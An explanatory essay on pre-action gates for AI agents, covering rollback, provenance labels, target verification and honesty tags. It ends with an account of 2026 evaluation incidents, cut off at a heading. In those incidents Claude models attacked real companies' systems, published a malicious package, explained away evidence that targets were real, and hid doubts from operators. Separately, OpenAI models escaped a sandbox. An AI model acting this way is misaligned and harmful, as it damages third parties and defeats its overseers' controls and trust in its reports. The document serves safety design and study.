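In a dry run, a tool reports what a command would do without doing it. This takes little more than an extra call and the time to read the result. The preview can be wrong if conditions change before the real command runs. If the agent leaves out the dry-run setting or the tool ignores it, the command runs for real. The preview also adds a realistic description of the command's effects, such as a deletion, to the agent's text, and the agent could later mistake it for a report that they happened.

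If a planning-only mode like Replit's removes the tools that change anything, it avoids the risk of a forgotten setting, but the agent can't do any of the work until someone ends the mode. The plan is still in the conversation then, often with the exact commands, so the agent can carry out a step that nobody approved. The mode therefore still needs a gate when users switch it off.

### Staged and reversible actions

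GoEX, an early design for language-model agents proposed in 2024 by Shishir Patil and colleagues, emphasised letting people undo an agent's actions and limiting the damage those actions could do. More recent systems borrow the idea of a transaction from databases. A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. In *Agentic Transaction* (2026), for example, an agent's work becomes final only if it meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system reverses the work's effects or compensates for them.

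*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) handles actions according to whether they can be delayed or undone. It delays changes to local files until the transaction commits. It makes refundable bookings immediately and cancels them if the transaction fails. It holds emails and payments until the end because nothing can reliably undo them.

The researchers tested this with workflows that should not have sent an email, for example because a tool had failed or the agent had chosen a different plan.

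| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Undoing actions afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring an earlier state and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with email wrongly classified | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 valid emails, so Atomix did not stop the invalid ones by blocking everything. Two older methods sent no invalid emails either, but they needed more custom code for each tool. Atomix needs about 17 lines of code per tool and adds only microseconds to a tool call, but someone has to classify each tool's actions correctly.

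Mohammadi and colleagues list database writes as reversible but deletions as irreversible. If the cloud agent's developer classifies "delete database" as a database write, Atomix will run it immediately and rely on restoring the database later. The restoration would fail if the deletion also removed the backups, as happened at PocketOS.

Transactions also let an agent explore several plans at once, which computer scientists call speculative execution. Atomix gives each plan its own transaction, commits the chosen one and aborts the rest. But it still actually performs reversible actions in the plans it later abandons, and outsiders can see those actions before it undoes them. Mohammadi and colleagues contrast this approach with Speculative Actions, a 2026 system that predicts what an agent will do next.

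When Atomix holds an email, it reports to the agent that the email is queued. If the agent records the email as sent, it mistakes a planned action for a completed one. Atomix also cannot guarantee that two irreversible actions both happen or both fail, because one may succeed before the other fails.

Cordon, the system by Chen and colleagues, delays the decision until it can examine a whole task. It makes local changes in a separate copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. Before finalising anything, it traces how earlier results led to each change or message. In one example, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable alone, but together they could reveal the key.

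The researchers tested 45 workflows that would break a rule if nobody intervened. Existing kinds of defence caught 14 before the harm was final, and Cordon caught all 45. Its median time to reverse changes was about 4 milliseconds. Tasks took about a quarter less time with Cordon than in an unprotected system, but this excludes time spent waiting for human approval, which may be the biggest drawback of a gate in practice.

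Cordon's separate copy is a simulation whose changes can be applied to the live system. If the cloud agent deletes the bookings database in the copy, the live database is unaffected until Cordon commits the change. The final check therefore has to establish that someone wanted the database deleted, not just a forecast of what deleting it would do.

### Labels checked at the tool call

A gate can also allow or block an action based on where the information behind it came from. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two language models. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, one model writes a plan as a short program using only the user's request. The other reads untrusted material, such as emails, but can't call tools or instruct the first model. A separate program carries out the plan and labels every value with its source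 and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy uses these labels to allow or deny the call.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, while completing a comparable share of the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the approach to groups of agents and suggests that better planning models will reduce its drawbacks.

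FIDES uses a single planning model but hides untrusted data from it. The planner receives a placeholder, such as a variable name, and can pass the hidden data to a tool without reading it. If it needs information about the data, it can query an isolated model. Costa and colleagues measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed using GPT-4o without an attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no check | Ordinary agent, with check | FIDES, with check |
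|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% |

In most settings, the check caused both agents to complete considerably fewer tasks, although the drop was usually smaller for FIDES. The policy made some failures unavoidable. For example, the agent could not pay a bill by following instructions in a file it had no reason to trust. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model of the time, FIDES without the check came within 6.3% of the ordinary agent's performance, so the losses may well be smaller with newer models.

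Some harmful influence still gets through. A malicious email can make the isolated model write a misleading summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. In another test, a user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large payment, assumed it was suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The check allowed this because the agent had used only trusted data, even though its conclusion was a guess.

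By default, these labels would not protect against the agent's own simulations. FIDES gives a model's output the combined label of everything the model has read. If the employee and the company's records are trusted, the agent's imagined deletion is labeled trusted too, and so is a delete call that follows it. CaMeL has a similar gap because its planner could misread a trusted question about deletion and include the deletion in its plan.

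A designer could add a label for supposed or simulated material, since FIDES works with any labels it can combine. But once a simulation entered the planner's text, everything the planner wrote afterwards would carry that label, and the gate would block all important actions. A better design would run the simulation in the isolated model and pass only a short, fixed-format answer to the planner through the permitted channel.

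### A token that separates rehearsal from action

The Reflective Ethical Engine, or REE, uses the moment of commitment to control learning as well as action. It is an unreviewed design by one developer, Daniel Golden, and borrows from theories of how the brain selects movements. *E3* describes the component that chooses a plan and commits to it. When it commits, this component issues a commit-boundary token, a record that identifies the chosen plan, the authority for it, the time and the permissions then in force. The token also sets how long the system may attribute later outcomes to that commitment.

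The token separates two kinds of error. Before the component issues it, a bad predicted outcome is an error of rehearsal. Afterwards, a difference between the predicted and actual outcome is an error of action. In *Agency and Responsibility Flow*, errors of rehearsal can affect how the system searches for and ranks plans, but not its lasting memories or policy. Memories and policy can change only after a real outcome that the system can trace to a token.

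If the cloud agent followed this rule, it could imagine a disastrous deletion and rank that plan lower, but it could not record the imagined disaster as a memory. The rule would also prevent the false learning in the Dyna example, but Dyna would lose the faster learning it gets from imagined steps.

REE has three gates, which control the release of actions, changes of task and changes of motivation. They set their thresholds the same way but receive different information, so one can be blocked without blocking the others. Golden recommends running checks in a fixed order, with danger and authority first and motivation later, so that a strong motive can't override a missing permission.

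Golden reports that a related gate, meant to protect an action in progress from competing plans, failed its tests in the first two versions. He attributes this to the test environment, a grid in which every action took one step, so there was never anything to interrupt. This explanation is plausible, but the gate still has no successful test. Neither document reports a test of the token itself, and *E3* lists the token's format and the handling of conflicts between gates as unfinished.

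In *V3/V4 Phase Substrate Boundary* (2026), Golden writes that the current version's tags, which are meant to catch invented content, also can't model a failure in which imagined content arrives through the perception channel.

### When the record is right and the beliefs are wrong

Marsden and colleagues tested a gate in a simulated mining settlement. A ledger checks every attempted act against the state of the simulated world, then accepts or refuses the act. In one experiment, the researchers told all five inhabitants the same falsehood about a nonexistent batch of material. The researchers ran each version three times, with each run lasting a simulated week.

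| Treatment of the source | What happened to the false claim | Attempts based on it in each run | Attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Entered the inhabitants' beliefs | 961, 837, 877 | 0 |
| Not screened | Entered the inhabitants' beliefs | 884, 992, 897 | 0 |
| Distrusted | Rejected at every delivery | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The ledger rejected all 5,455 attempts by the inhabitants who had accepted the claim, and the researchers could fully trace 5,448 of these attempts to the claim. The record stayed correct, but the inhabitants still wasted about 900 attempts per run. Only screening the claim before the inhabitants believed it prevented these wasted attempts. The screening relied on a trust level that the researchers had set, though, so it would also have rejected true claims from the same source.

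An earlier experiment is closer to the problem of simulation. The inhabitants formed speculative hypotheses while "asleep", a stage in which they processed what they had learned. In each of three runs, one hypothesis led them to keep trying to move ore that had already reached its destination, and the ledger rejected 813, 835 and 836 of these attempts. The hypotheses had provenance tags, but the inhabitants didn't check them before acting or learn from the rejections.

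The inhabitants in both experiments were rule-based programs. When a language model replaced them in a test involving a reserved resource, it was refused only 1, 1 and 3 times, compared with 42, 41 and 39 times for the programs. A language-model agent might therefore waste far fewer attempts. None of the experiments tested a capable agent that was trying to get around the ledger.

The false claim was also easy to contain because the ledger showed that the material didn't exist. But the bookings database exists, so a ledger that checked only the state of the world would let the cloud agent delete it even for a bad reason. The gate also needs to check the instruction and its grounds.

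### How small error rates add up

Suppose the cloud agent rehearses 10,000 deletions, each rehearsal produces a real tool call, and the gate wrongly releases 1% of those calls. On average, this would cause 100 real deletions. With only 100 rehearsed calls, the chance of at least one real deletion is still 63% if the errors are independent.

A perfect test score may not rule out occasional errors. Atomix sent none of the 500 invalid emails, but the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs up to 0.74%. At that upper limit, 10,000 rehearsed calls would cause 74 real actions. Testers would need about 37,000 error-free trials to bring the limit down to one in 10,000 by the same method.

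A second gate with a 1% error rate would reduce the expected number of deletions from 100 to 1 if its mistakes were independent of the first gate's. But if both gates relied on the same wrong label, the second might stop none of them. Keeping rehearsed calls away from the gate is more dependable. If the agent ran 9,800 of its 10,000 rehearsals in an environment with no access to the live account, only 200 would reach the gate, and a 1% error rate would cause 2 deletions on average.

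Human reviewers make mistakes too. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people asked to approve too many actions stop paying attention. If the gate holds every minor edit for approval, the employee may approve a deletion out of habit.

### Distorted choices that pass every check

A gate can stop an action, but the simulation may already have affected which action the agent proposes. Suppose the employee asks the agent to free some storage, and it may either archive old bookings or delete old logs. The agent vividly imagines the archive failing, so it chooses to delete the logs, which the company later needs for an audit. The proposal passes every check because the instruction is real, the agent has permission and the facts are current. A gate also can't catch the agent's failure to propose an action, such as when it skips a backup because it mistakes an imagined one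 for a real one.

This objection is correct, but a gate still limits how much harm a distorted choice can do, because the agent can't take actions the checks don't allow. The structured proposal also makes some distortions easier to detect. Before releasing an irreversible action, the program could give a fresh copy of the model the same facts and the permitted summary, without the full simulation. If the copy proposes something different, the gate can hold the original proposal for a person to review.

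Costa and colleagues describe related work by Shoaib Siddiqui and colleagues, who identify the messages that influenced a response and regenerate it using only those messages. Haryanto similarly recommends a planner that keeps no memory between calls and works only from the current instruction and evidence.

A second proposal requires another model call, and random variation will sometimes cause a needless hold. These drawbacks are easier to justify for deletions and payments than for routine edits. Agreement between the proposals doesn't prove that the choice is good, because both copies may rely on the same wrong forecast. The comparison also examines only the proposed action, so the agent's stored notes and future training data need their own checks.

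## How a gate can establish that a target is real

A commitment gate's target check has to establish which system an action would affect and whether that system is live. The gate could look up the database's identifier in a record that the company keeps. This is more reliable than having the cloud agent judge from appearances, such as customer names that look invented, because developers deliberately make test systems look like live ones.

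### What appearances can show

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. During several such exercises in 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real companies' systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), these exercises commonly include realistic details, so a realistic-looking target is not clear evidence of a real one.

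Real systems also have oddities that can look like mistakes in a simulation. Anthropic's later assessment of the incidents describes an internal research model that tested whether the internet it had reached was genuine. A web request that had worked earlier now failed in 0.155 seconds, which the model thought too fast for a real round trip. It also found that a well-known public storage folder was missing. Although a security certificate exactly matched the genuine published one, the model wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet.

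*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that a sufficiently capable AI would not be fooled for long, because reality is vast and detailed, contains an explanation of how the AI came to exist, and reacts to clever actions in ways that are very hard to fake. This may be right about the world as a whole, but a gate has to check one target at a time. The cloud agent could establish with certainty that it was in the real world and still not have established whether a particular database held live bookings or a copy of last month's.

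### Acting on a small probability

Suppose the agent has to decide under uncertainty. Let p be the probability that the target is real, H the harm the action would do if it is, and B the benefit of going on. The agent should proceed only if

B > pH

With p = 0.05, H = 1,000 and B = 10, the expected harm is 50, so the agent should stop even though it thinks the target is almost certainly simulated. It could proceed only if p were below B/H, which is 1%.

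Anthropic's model Mythos 5 also estimated 5% when researchers paused a transcript of its incident and asked how likely the target was to be real. When they asked why it was going ahead, the model called its answer a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less, without any new evidence. With the invented values above, 2% would still be too high to justify going ahead, and 1% would only break even.

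The rule also shows when to investigate. If a check could reveal for certain whether the target was real, the agent would go on in the 95% of cases where it was simulated and stop in the rest. Its average payoff would be 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, compared with 0 for stopping at once. A check is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the payoff by less than 9.5, and looking up an identifier reduces it by almost nothing.

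Evidence that the target is real should raise p. When p is 5%, the odds that the target is real are 1 to 19. A cue that is twice as likely to appear on a real system as on a simulated one doubles those odds. But an agent that has already decided the target is simulated can dismiss each cue by reasoning that a good simulation would include it too. The table compares an agent that updates on each cue with one that dismisses them all, assuming that the cues are independent.

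| Cues seen | p if each cue doubles the odds | p if the agent explains each cue away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5% |
| 5 | 63% | 5% |
| 10 | 98% | 5% |

The last column would be correct for a detail that simulators always copy, but it is a mistake to treat every detail that way. Mythos 5 seems to have made a similar mistake. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident separately, the copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The two figures are not perfectly comparable, since the original reasoning often did not address whether the evidence was real, but the gap is very large.

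The starting value of p can also be wrong. Anthropic suggests that because many of its training environments are simulations, its models may lean towards assuming a target is simulated when they are unsure. That guess would usually be correct in training but could be disastrous in a customer's live account.

A gate that relies on the agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistake. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. But the reasoning can also help a monitor catch harm. In the internal research model's case, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused. It would be sensible for a gate to treat an agent's statement that a target is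 real as a reason to stop, but never to treat a statement that the target is simulated as permission to continue.

### The case for "real" as the default

With the same values, treating a simulated target as real loses the benefit of 10, while treating a real target as simulated causes a net loss of 990, the harm minus the benefit. Unless the two losses are close, the gate should treat a target as real until evidence other than the agent's opinion shows that it is simulated.

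This default also makes the gate's task easier, because the gate only has to recognise practice machines and can treat everything else as real. A developer can label every practice machine it builds, which would be impossible to do for every real system on the internet.

The default can distort testing, because a developer whose model refuses to attack practice machines may underestimate what it could do for a criminal. Reliable labels remove most of this problem by allowing the gate to let the model attack the labelled machines. The default applies only to targets that the agent can reach through its tools, so the cloud agent can still reason about deleting the bookings database.

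### How infrastructure can settle the question

Network isolation keeps an agent from damaging live systems, whatever it believes, because it can't reach them. In the Anthropic incidents, the prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now recommends that the only outside connection lead to the model itself, and that the access keys for that connection be stored outside the test environment. Testers should verify this before every evaluation.

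The check has to include indirect routes. The internal research model got online by sending its traffic through the practice targets, which had internet access. Software flaws can also break isolation. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment and enter the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

**Separate credentials.** The company can give the cloud agent a key that only the test account accepts. If the agent sends a delete command to the live account by mistake, it gets an error message. But this protects only against misuse of keys that the company issued. Mythos 5, for example, entered a security firm's database with credentials that the firm's software had leaked to it.

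**Lists of targets.** The gate can block every action whose destination is not on a list of permitted accounts or network addresses. Names are not precise enough for this list. In one exercise, a fictional company had almost the same name as a real one, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs. A list of addresses would have excluded the real company. Because cloud providers reassign addresses, each entry should have an expiry date.

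Before a run, testers can search public registries for every name they have invented to check that none is already in use. They can also give test addresses endings such as .test and .example, which internet standards reserve so that these addresses don't collide with real websites. But an unused name can still be unsafe, because the model may register it during the run. Mythos 5 read that employees of its fictional target installed a software package that did not exist on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. The model then published a malicious package under that name. To prevent this, the testers would have had to register the name themselves or block access to PyPI.

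**Signed environment identity.** A practice machine can prove what it is by cryptographic means:

1. The platform that creates practice machines keeps a secret signing key.
2. For each new machine, it signs a certificate that states the machine's identifier, public key, exercise and expiry date.
3. Before releasing an action, the gate sends the target a random number. The target signs it with its own secret key, which shows that it is the machine named in the certificate and did not just copy the file.
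4. The gate treats any target that fails this test as real.

Anthropic now similarly requires its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. A certificate can't show what else a machine affects, such as the live database that Replit's preview app used. A practice machine that forwards traffic to the internet would also pass the identity check, so signed identity works only when combined with isolation.

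**Validation before a run.** Anthropic asks its evaluation partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, the closed environment where it will work. The model first studies the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the trial closely, and it runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. A short trial could easily miss a rare kind of escape that would occur in an evaluation with thousands of runs.

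Partners should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents often look for other targets when the intended one is unavailable. A solvable exercise can still break later, as happened when the internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work. Testers should therefore also check that the agent can end a broken task. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's case and allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

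### What the developers and testers changed

Many of these recommendations date from 31 August 2026, when Anthropic described its response to the incidents. It had also built a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has applied the new practices to its own cyber evaluations and has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to the same practices.

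As one of the changes, Anthropic now recommends writing "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". The recommended wording is an instruction, so it still applies if the network is open by mistake. The other wording would then be false, and a model that believed it would have a reason to think that any website it reached was fake.

According to the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools, and some of them used it to take unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI is adding finer network controls to its simulated networks, and staff will have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also introducing real-time monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. Its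 existing sandboxing guidelines recommend fitting the sandbox to the design of each evaluation.

Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* adds that the company set out plans to improve security and published an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI models. A pause gives developers time to fix their environments, but it does not alone help a gate identify a target. Irregular was still doing its own investigation when Anthropic first disclosed the incidents in July.

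These are mostly the organisations' own accounts of what they have done or plan to do. It would be more informative to know how often the new controls stop an agent that has mistaken a live system for a practice one.

### Whether the target is authorised

A gate could avoid some of these difficulties by checking whether the agent has permission to act on a target instead of whether the target is real. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos takes a similar view in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, describing the problem as an inability to tell authorised targets from unauthorised ones. He adds that authorising an attack on one target does not limit where the agent goes, so people should assume the agent can reach the whole internet until they have proved otherwise.

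Whether a target is real does not determine whether a system has permission to attack it. A company may hire testers to attack its live website, which makes that real target legitimate. A simulated target, such as the server that records the scores in an exercise, can be off limits. The internal research model assumed that nearby machines belonged to other competitors and that it could therefore attack them. Even if it had been right about who owned them, it had no permission to attack them.

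The Opus 4.7 incident is the best evidence for this view. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic replayed parts of the transcript with different additions and measured how often the model acted on the company's system.

| Addition to the transcript | Replays in which the model acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
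| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but evidence about permission made a large difference. Most of the activity that continued after the notice was only reading. Mythos 5 produced different reasoning, with repeated claims that its surroundings were simulated, so these results may not hold for every model.

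Models can be as unreliable about whether they have permission as about whether a target is real. 75% of Opus 4.7's answers stated that it was authorised. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always answered that it did not. The gate should therefore check authority against a record, and it must also check that whoever gave permission had the right to give it, because the designer of an exercise can't authorise an attack on someone else's company.

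The permission has to cover the action as well as the target. AISI's agents were allowed to download tools from the internet, but one of them submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where developers share software. A gate that blocked every real site would also have stopped the downloads, and one that approved all of GitHub would have let the malicious code through.

It is better for a gate to check first whether an action is authorised, but it must also check whether the target is real. An employee may authorise the deletion of a live database, believing it is a test copy. The permission is genuine, so the gate can catch the mistake only by checking whether the database is live. A wrong decision also does more harm on a live system than on a practice machine, so a gate could accept a standing permission for practice machines and require a named person's approval for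 each deletion on a live system.

### Statements that a model can believe

When a gate blocks an action because the target is real, it has to give the agent that reason, or the agent may look for another route to the same target. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a line added to a tool's output stating that the host was live, on the public internet and not a replica. Subtler signs that the host was real had not changed the model's behaviour, but after this line it never tried to upload its package by the original route. In 22% of the replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

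The experiment itself depended on pretence, because another Claude model invented the tool outputs in the longer replays. If models learn that testers write such lines, they may stop believing them even when they are true. Developers therefore need a way to say "this is real" that they use only when it is true.

Lukas Finnveden proposed something similar in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), so that companies could make credible deals with AI systems whose goals differ from their own. A company would choose a piece of text, an "honesty string", and commit to never deceiving a model when that text is present. Testers could still invent scenarios as long as they left the string out. The company would filter the string out of users' messages so that nobody else could exploit it.

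Finnveden also considers a cryptographic version, in which the company proves its identity with a secret key. He knows of no way for a language model to verify such a proof in its own forward pass, the computation that produces each token. The model would need an outside tool, which it would then have to trust. A gate is an ordinary program, so it can check signatures itself. It could verify a target's identity and then send the result to the model with the honesty string attached.

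Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) replaces the string with a pair of tags around each trusted statement. Under the policy, only designated administrators may use the tags, the company logs every use, and a compliance officer reviews the log each quarter. The company also trains its models to distinguish the real tags from close imitations. If an agent browses the web, the filter would also have to cover the pages the agent reads, because anyone could put a copy of the tags on a website.

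A model should not treat a statement as false just because it has no tags. Forethought wants companies to use tags rarely and says a missing tag should normally not count as significant evidence of deception. An untagged target system therefore still counts as real by default.

However, an honest statement can still be false. The draft policy forbids intentional deception, but Anthropic did not know that its statement about internet access was false. If that statement had carried honesty tags, the models would have had even more reason to think the real internet was a simulation. A developer should therefore tag a claim about the environment only after the infrastructure has verified it.

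Never using the tags falsely also limits what testers can learn, because they can't tag a fake target as real and watch what the model does. Redwood Research's article accepts a version of this trade-off, in which a developer can test a model on every plausible kind of input or communicate credibly with it, but not both. Forethought allows an exception for models that must withstand arbitrary inputs, provided that the developer trains them not to rely on the tags. For targets, the company could partly avoid the problem by setting up a live server of its own that contains nothing valuable, truthfully telling the model that the server is real and off limits, and seeing whether the model leaves it alone.

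Testers can also avoid some false statements without revealing which parts of a test are staged. Finnveden suggests telling models that some of the information they receive on certain topics is false, without saying which. In an exercise, testers could similarly tell the model that some systems it can reach may be real and that it is allowed to act only on those on a given list. That statement is true whether or not the sandbox works as intended, and testers can still observe what the model does when it finds a system that is not on the list.

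## Real systems treated as simulated: the incidents of 2026

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, several language models attacked real systems after concluding that the systems were simulated or part of the exercise. The best-documented cases are four incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic kept the transcripts, so its researchers could rerun the models from chosen points and find out what would have stopped them.

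### The four incidents

All four incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside company. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have internet access. None of the prompts listed the systems that the models were allowed to interact with. In each run, a single copy of a model worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products.

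| Model | What it did | How it usually described the target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over an outside machine and read one person's information | Part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Entered a real company's web application, then copied and altered user records | A real company taking part in the exercise | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
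| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and entered a security company's database | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Attacked systems near its target and gained access to one | Simulated | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Mythos 5's package was public for less than an hour, and Anthropic believes that the 15 systems that installed it all belonged to security companies that scan new software. But the people whose records Opus 4.7 copied were not part of any exercise. When Anthropic first disclosed the incidents in July, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

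Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion into Hugging Face. Unlike OpenAI's models, the Claude models did not have to break out of isolation. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 runs, missed the January incident involving Opus 4.6. A later scan covered roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

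All four models misjudged the scope of their task, but only Mythos 5 and the internal research model did so mainly because they mistook real systems for simulated ones. They were also the only two that regularly described their surroundings as simulated. Opus 4.7 wrote that the company was real. The early version of Opus 4.6 never called its environment simulated, although 87% of its reasoning passages treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise.

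### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models don't act as their developers intend. It considered the models' false belief about their environment arguably reasonable because they had been told in the prompt that they had no internet access. But it criticised how far Mythos 5 went to publish its package. Anthropic also found it encouraging that the internal research model, the newest of the three then known to be involved, stopped by itself once it recognised that a target was real.

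On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew the claim that false belief explained the attacks. It still thought that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it now attributed the models' conduct to biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justified their actions) and recklessness (continuing a task even when this could cause harm). Anthropic admitted that, in its hurry to disclose the incidents, it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

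thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic, in a letter to Congress, blamed the incidents on the misconfiguration, a claim it later walked back. The cause matters for policy because a misconfigured network needs better engineering, while a model that explains away evidence of harm also needs different training.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still mainly blames the evaluation supply chain. It points out that all four incidents came from one partner's environments, and says that the models believed false information they had accidentally received. This explains well how the models reached real systems, but not why Mythos 5 kept believing that information after seeing so much evidence against it.

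### How Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence

Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions and reached the internet around action 30. At action 81, it noticed that the software registry's protection against automated sign-ups looked like something from the real internet. It then wrote that publishing its package on the real registry would be a real attack and unacceptable, but that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

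According to Anthropic, the model treated the systems as simulated partly because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. The certificates and the date were genuine. A date later than a model expects is weak evidence of a simulation, since people keep using models long after their training data ends.

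When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the tool outputs one at a time, they judged 79% to be probably real, compared with about 1% in the original run. Anthropic found that during that run the model had described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether another 27% were real, so the unaddressed outputs explain only part of the gap.

Some of the gap may still be justified. The separate copies were not given a prompt saying that everything was simulated, so they had less evidence of a simulation. A fairer comparison would give them the prompt along with each output. If they still classified most outputs as real, the prompt alone could not explain the original model's conclusion.

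Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it said they might in about 88% of answers. The rate stayed near 60% until about action 170 and fell to about 15% by action 250, long before the model published anything.

Part of the later pattern may come from compaction, in which the surrounding program replaces a long conversation with a summary. After the first compaction, at about action 870, the model almost never acknowledged possible real-world effects, including when it published the package. After the second, at about action 1,690, the rate of acknowledgment jumped to about 40% and then settled near 30%. The first summary may have left out the model's doubts, and the second may have restored some of them. Anthropic reports these changes but doesn't establish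 their cause.

The wording of the question also affected how often the model acknowledged possible harm. It did so in 13% of answers normally, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses its concerns when it communicates with people, but it could also mean that an invitation to write privately encourages speculation. The model acknowledged possible harm slightly less often just after dangerous actions (13%) than after other actions (17%), but that difference is weak evidence.

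When the model admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it took back the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. These contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of its beliefs.

### Changing what Mythos 5 saw

The researchers replayed the transcript from action 58, when Mythos 5 was still investigating its surroundings, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. At each point, they added details to the transcript that made the internet look more real or more simulated, then let the model continue for five turns.

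In replays from action 67, realistic details raised the share in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but did not significantly change what the model did. It took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of these replays, whichever details it saw. In replays from action 58, that rate was between 74% and 89% in every version.

If the model's stated belief had driven its actions, such a large change in the belief should have changed the actions too. But the model could write that a target might be real without concluding that somebody could be hurt. After the replays, the researchers asked whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems. The model acknowledged that they might in 17% of cases after realistic details, 10% without added details, and 3% after details suggesting a simulation. These figures combine both starting points,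 and the uncertainty ranges for the first two percentages overlap.

The blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet worked much better. It always stopped the original upload, but the model still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

The researchers also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They inserted it as a user message near points where the model had taken harmful actions, and varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the action.

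| Turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect because a few turns of the model's own activity could override an instruction it would otherwise have obeyed. The same pattern appeared in the Opus 4.7 and internal research model incidents. It also resembles Mouseli and Moayedi's result, in which models followed the plan they had reasoned out even when the facts they were given had changed.

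The experiment does not fully isolate momentum, since a model may just give more weight to recent instructions. A tester could separate the two explanations by putting three turns of unrelated, harmless work between the reminder and the decision. If the model then stopped in 90% of replays, its own attack would be the likely cause of the decline, while if it stopped in 40%, distance alone could explain the decline. In either case, a scope instruction at the start of a 30-hour run may have little effect by the end.

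### The model that stopped

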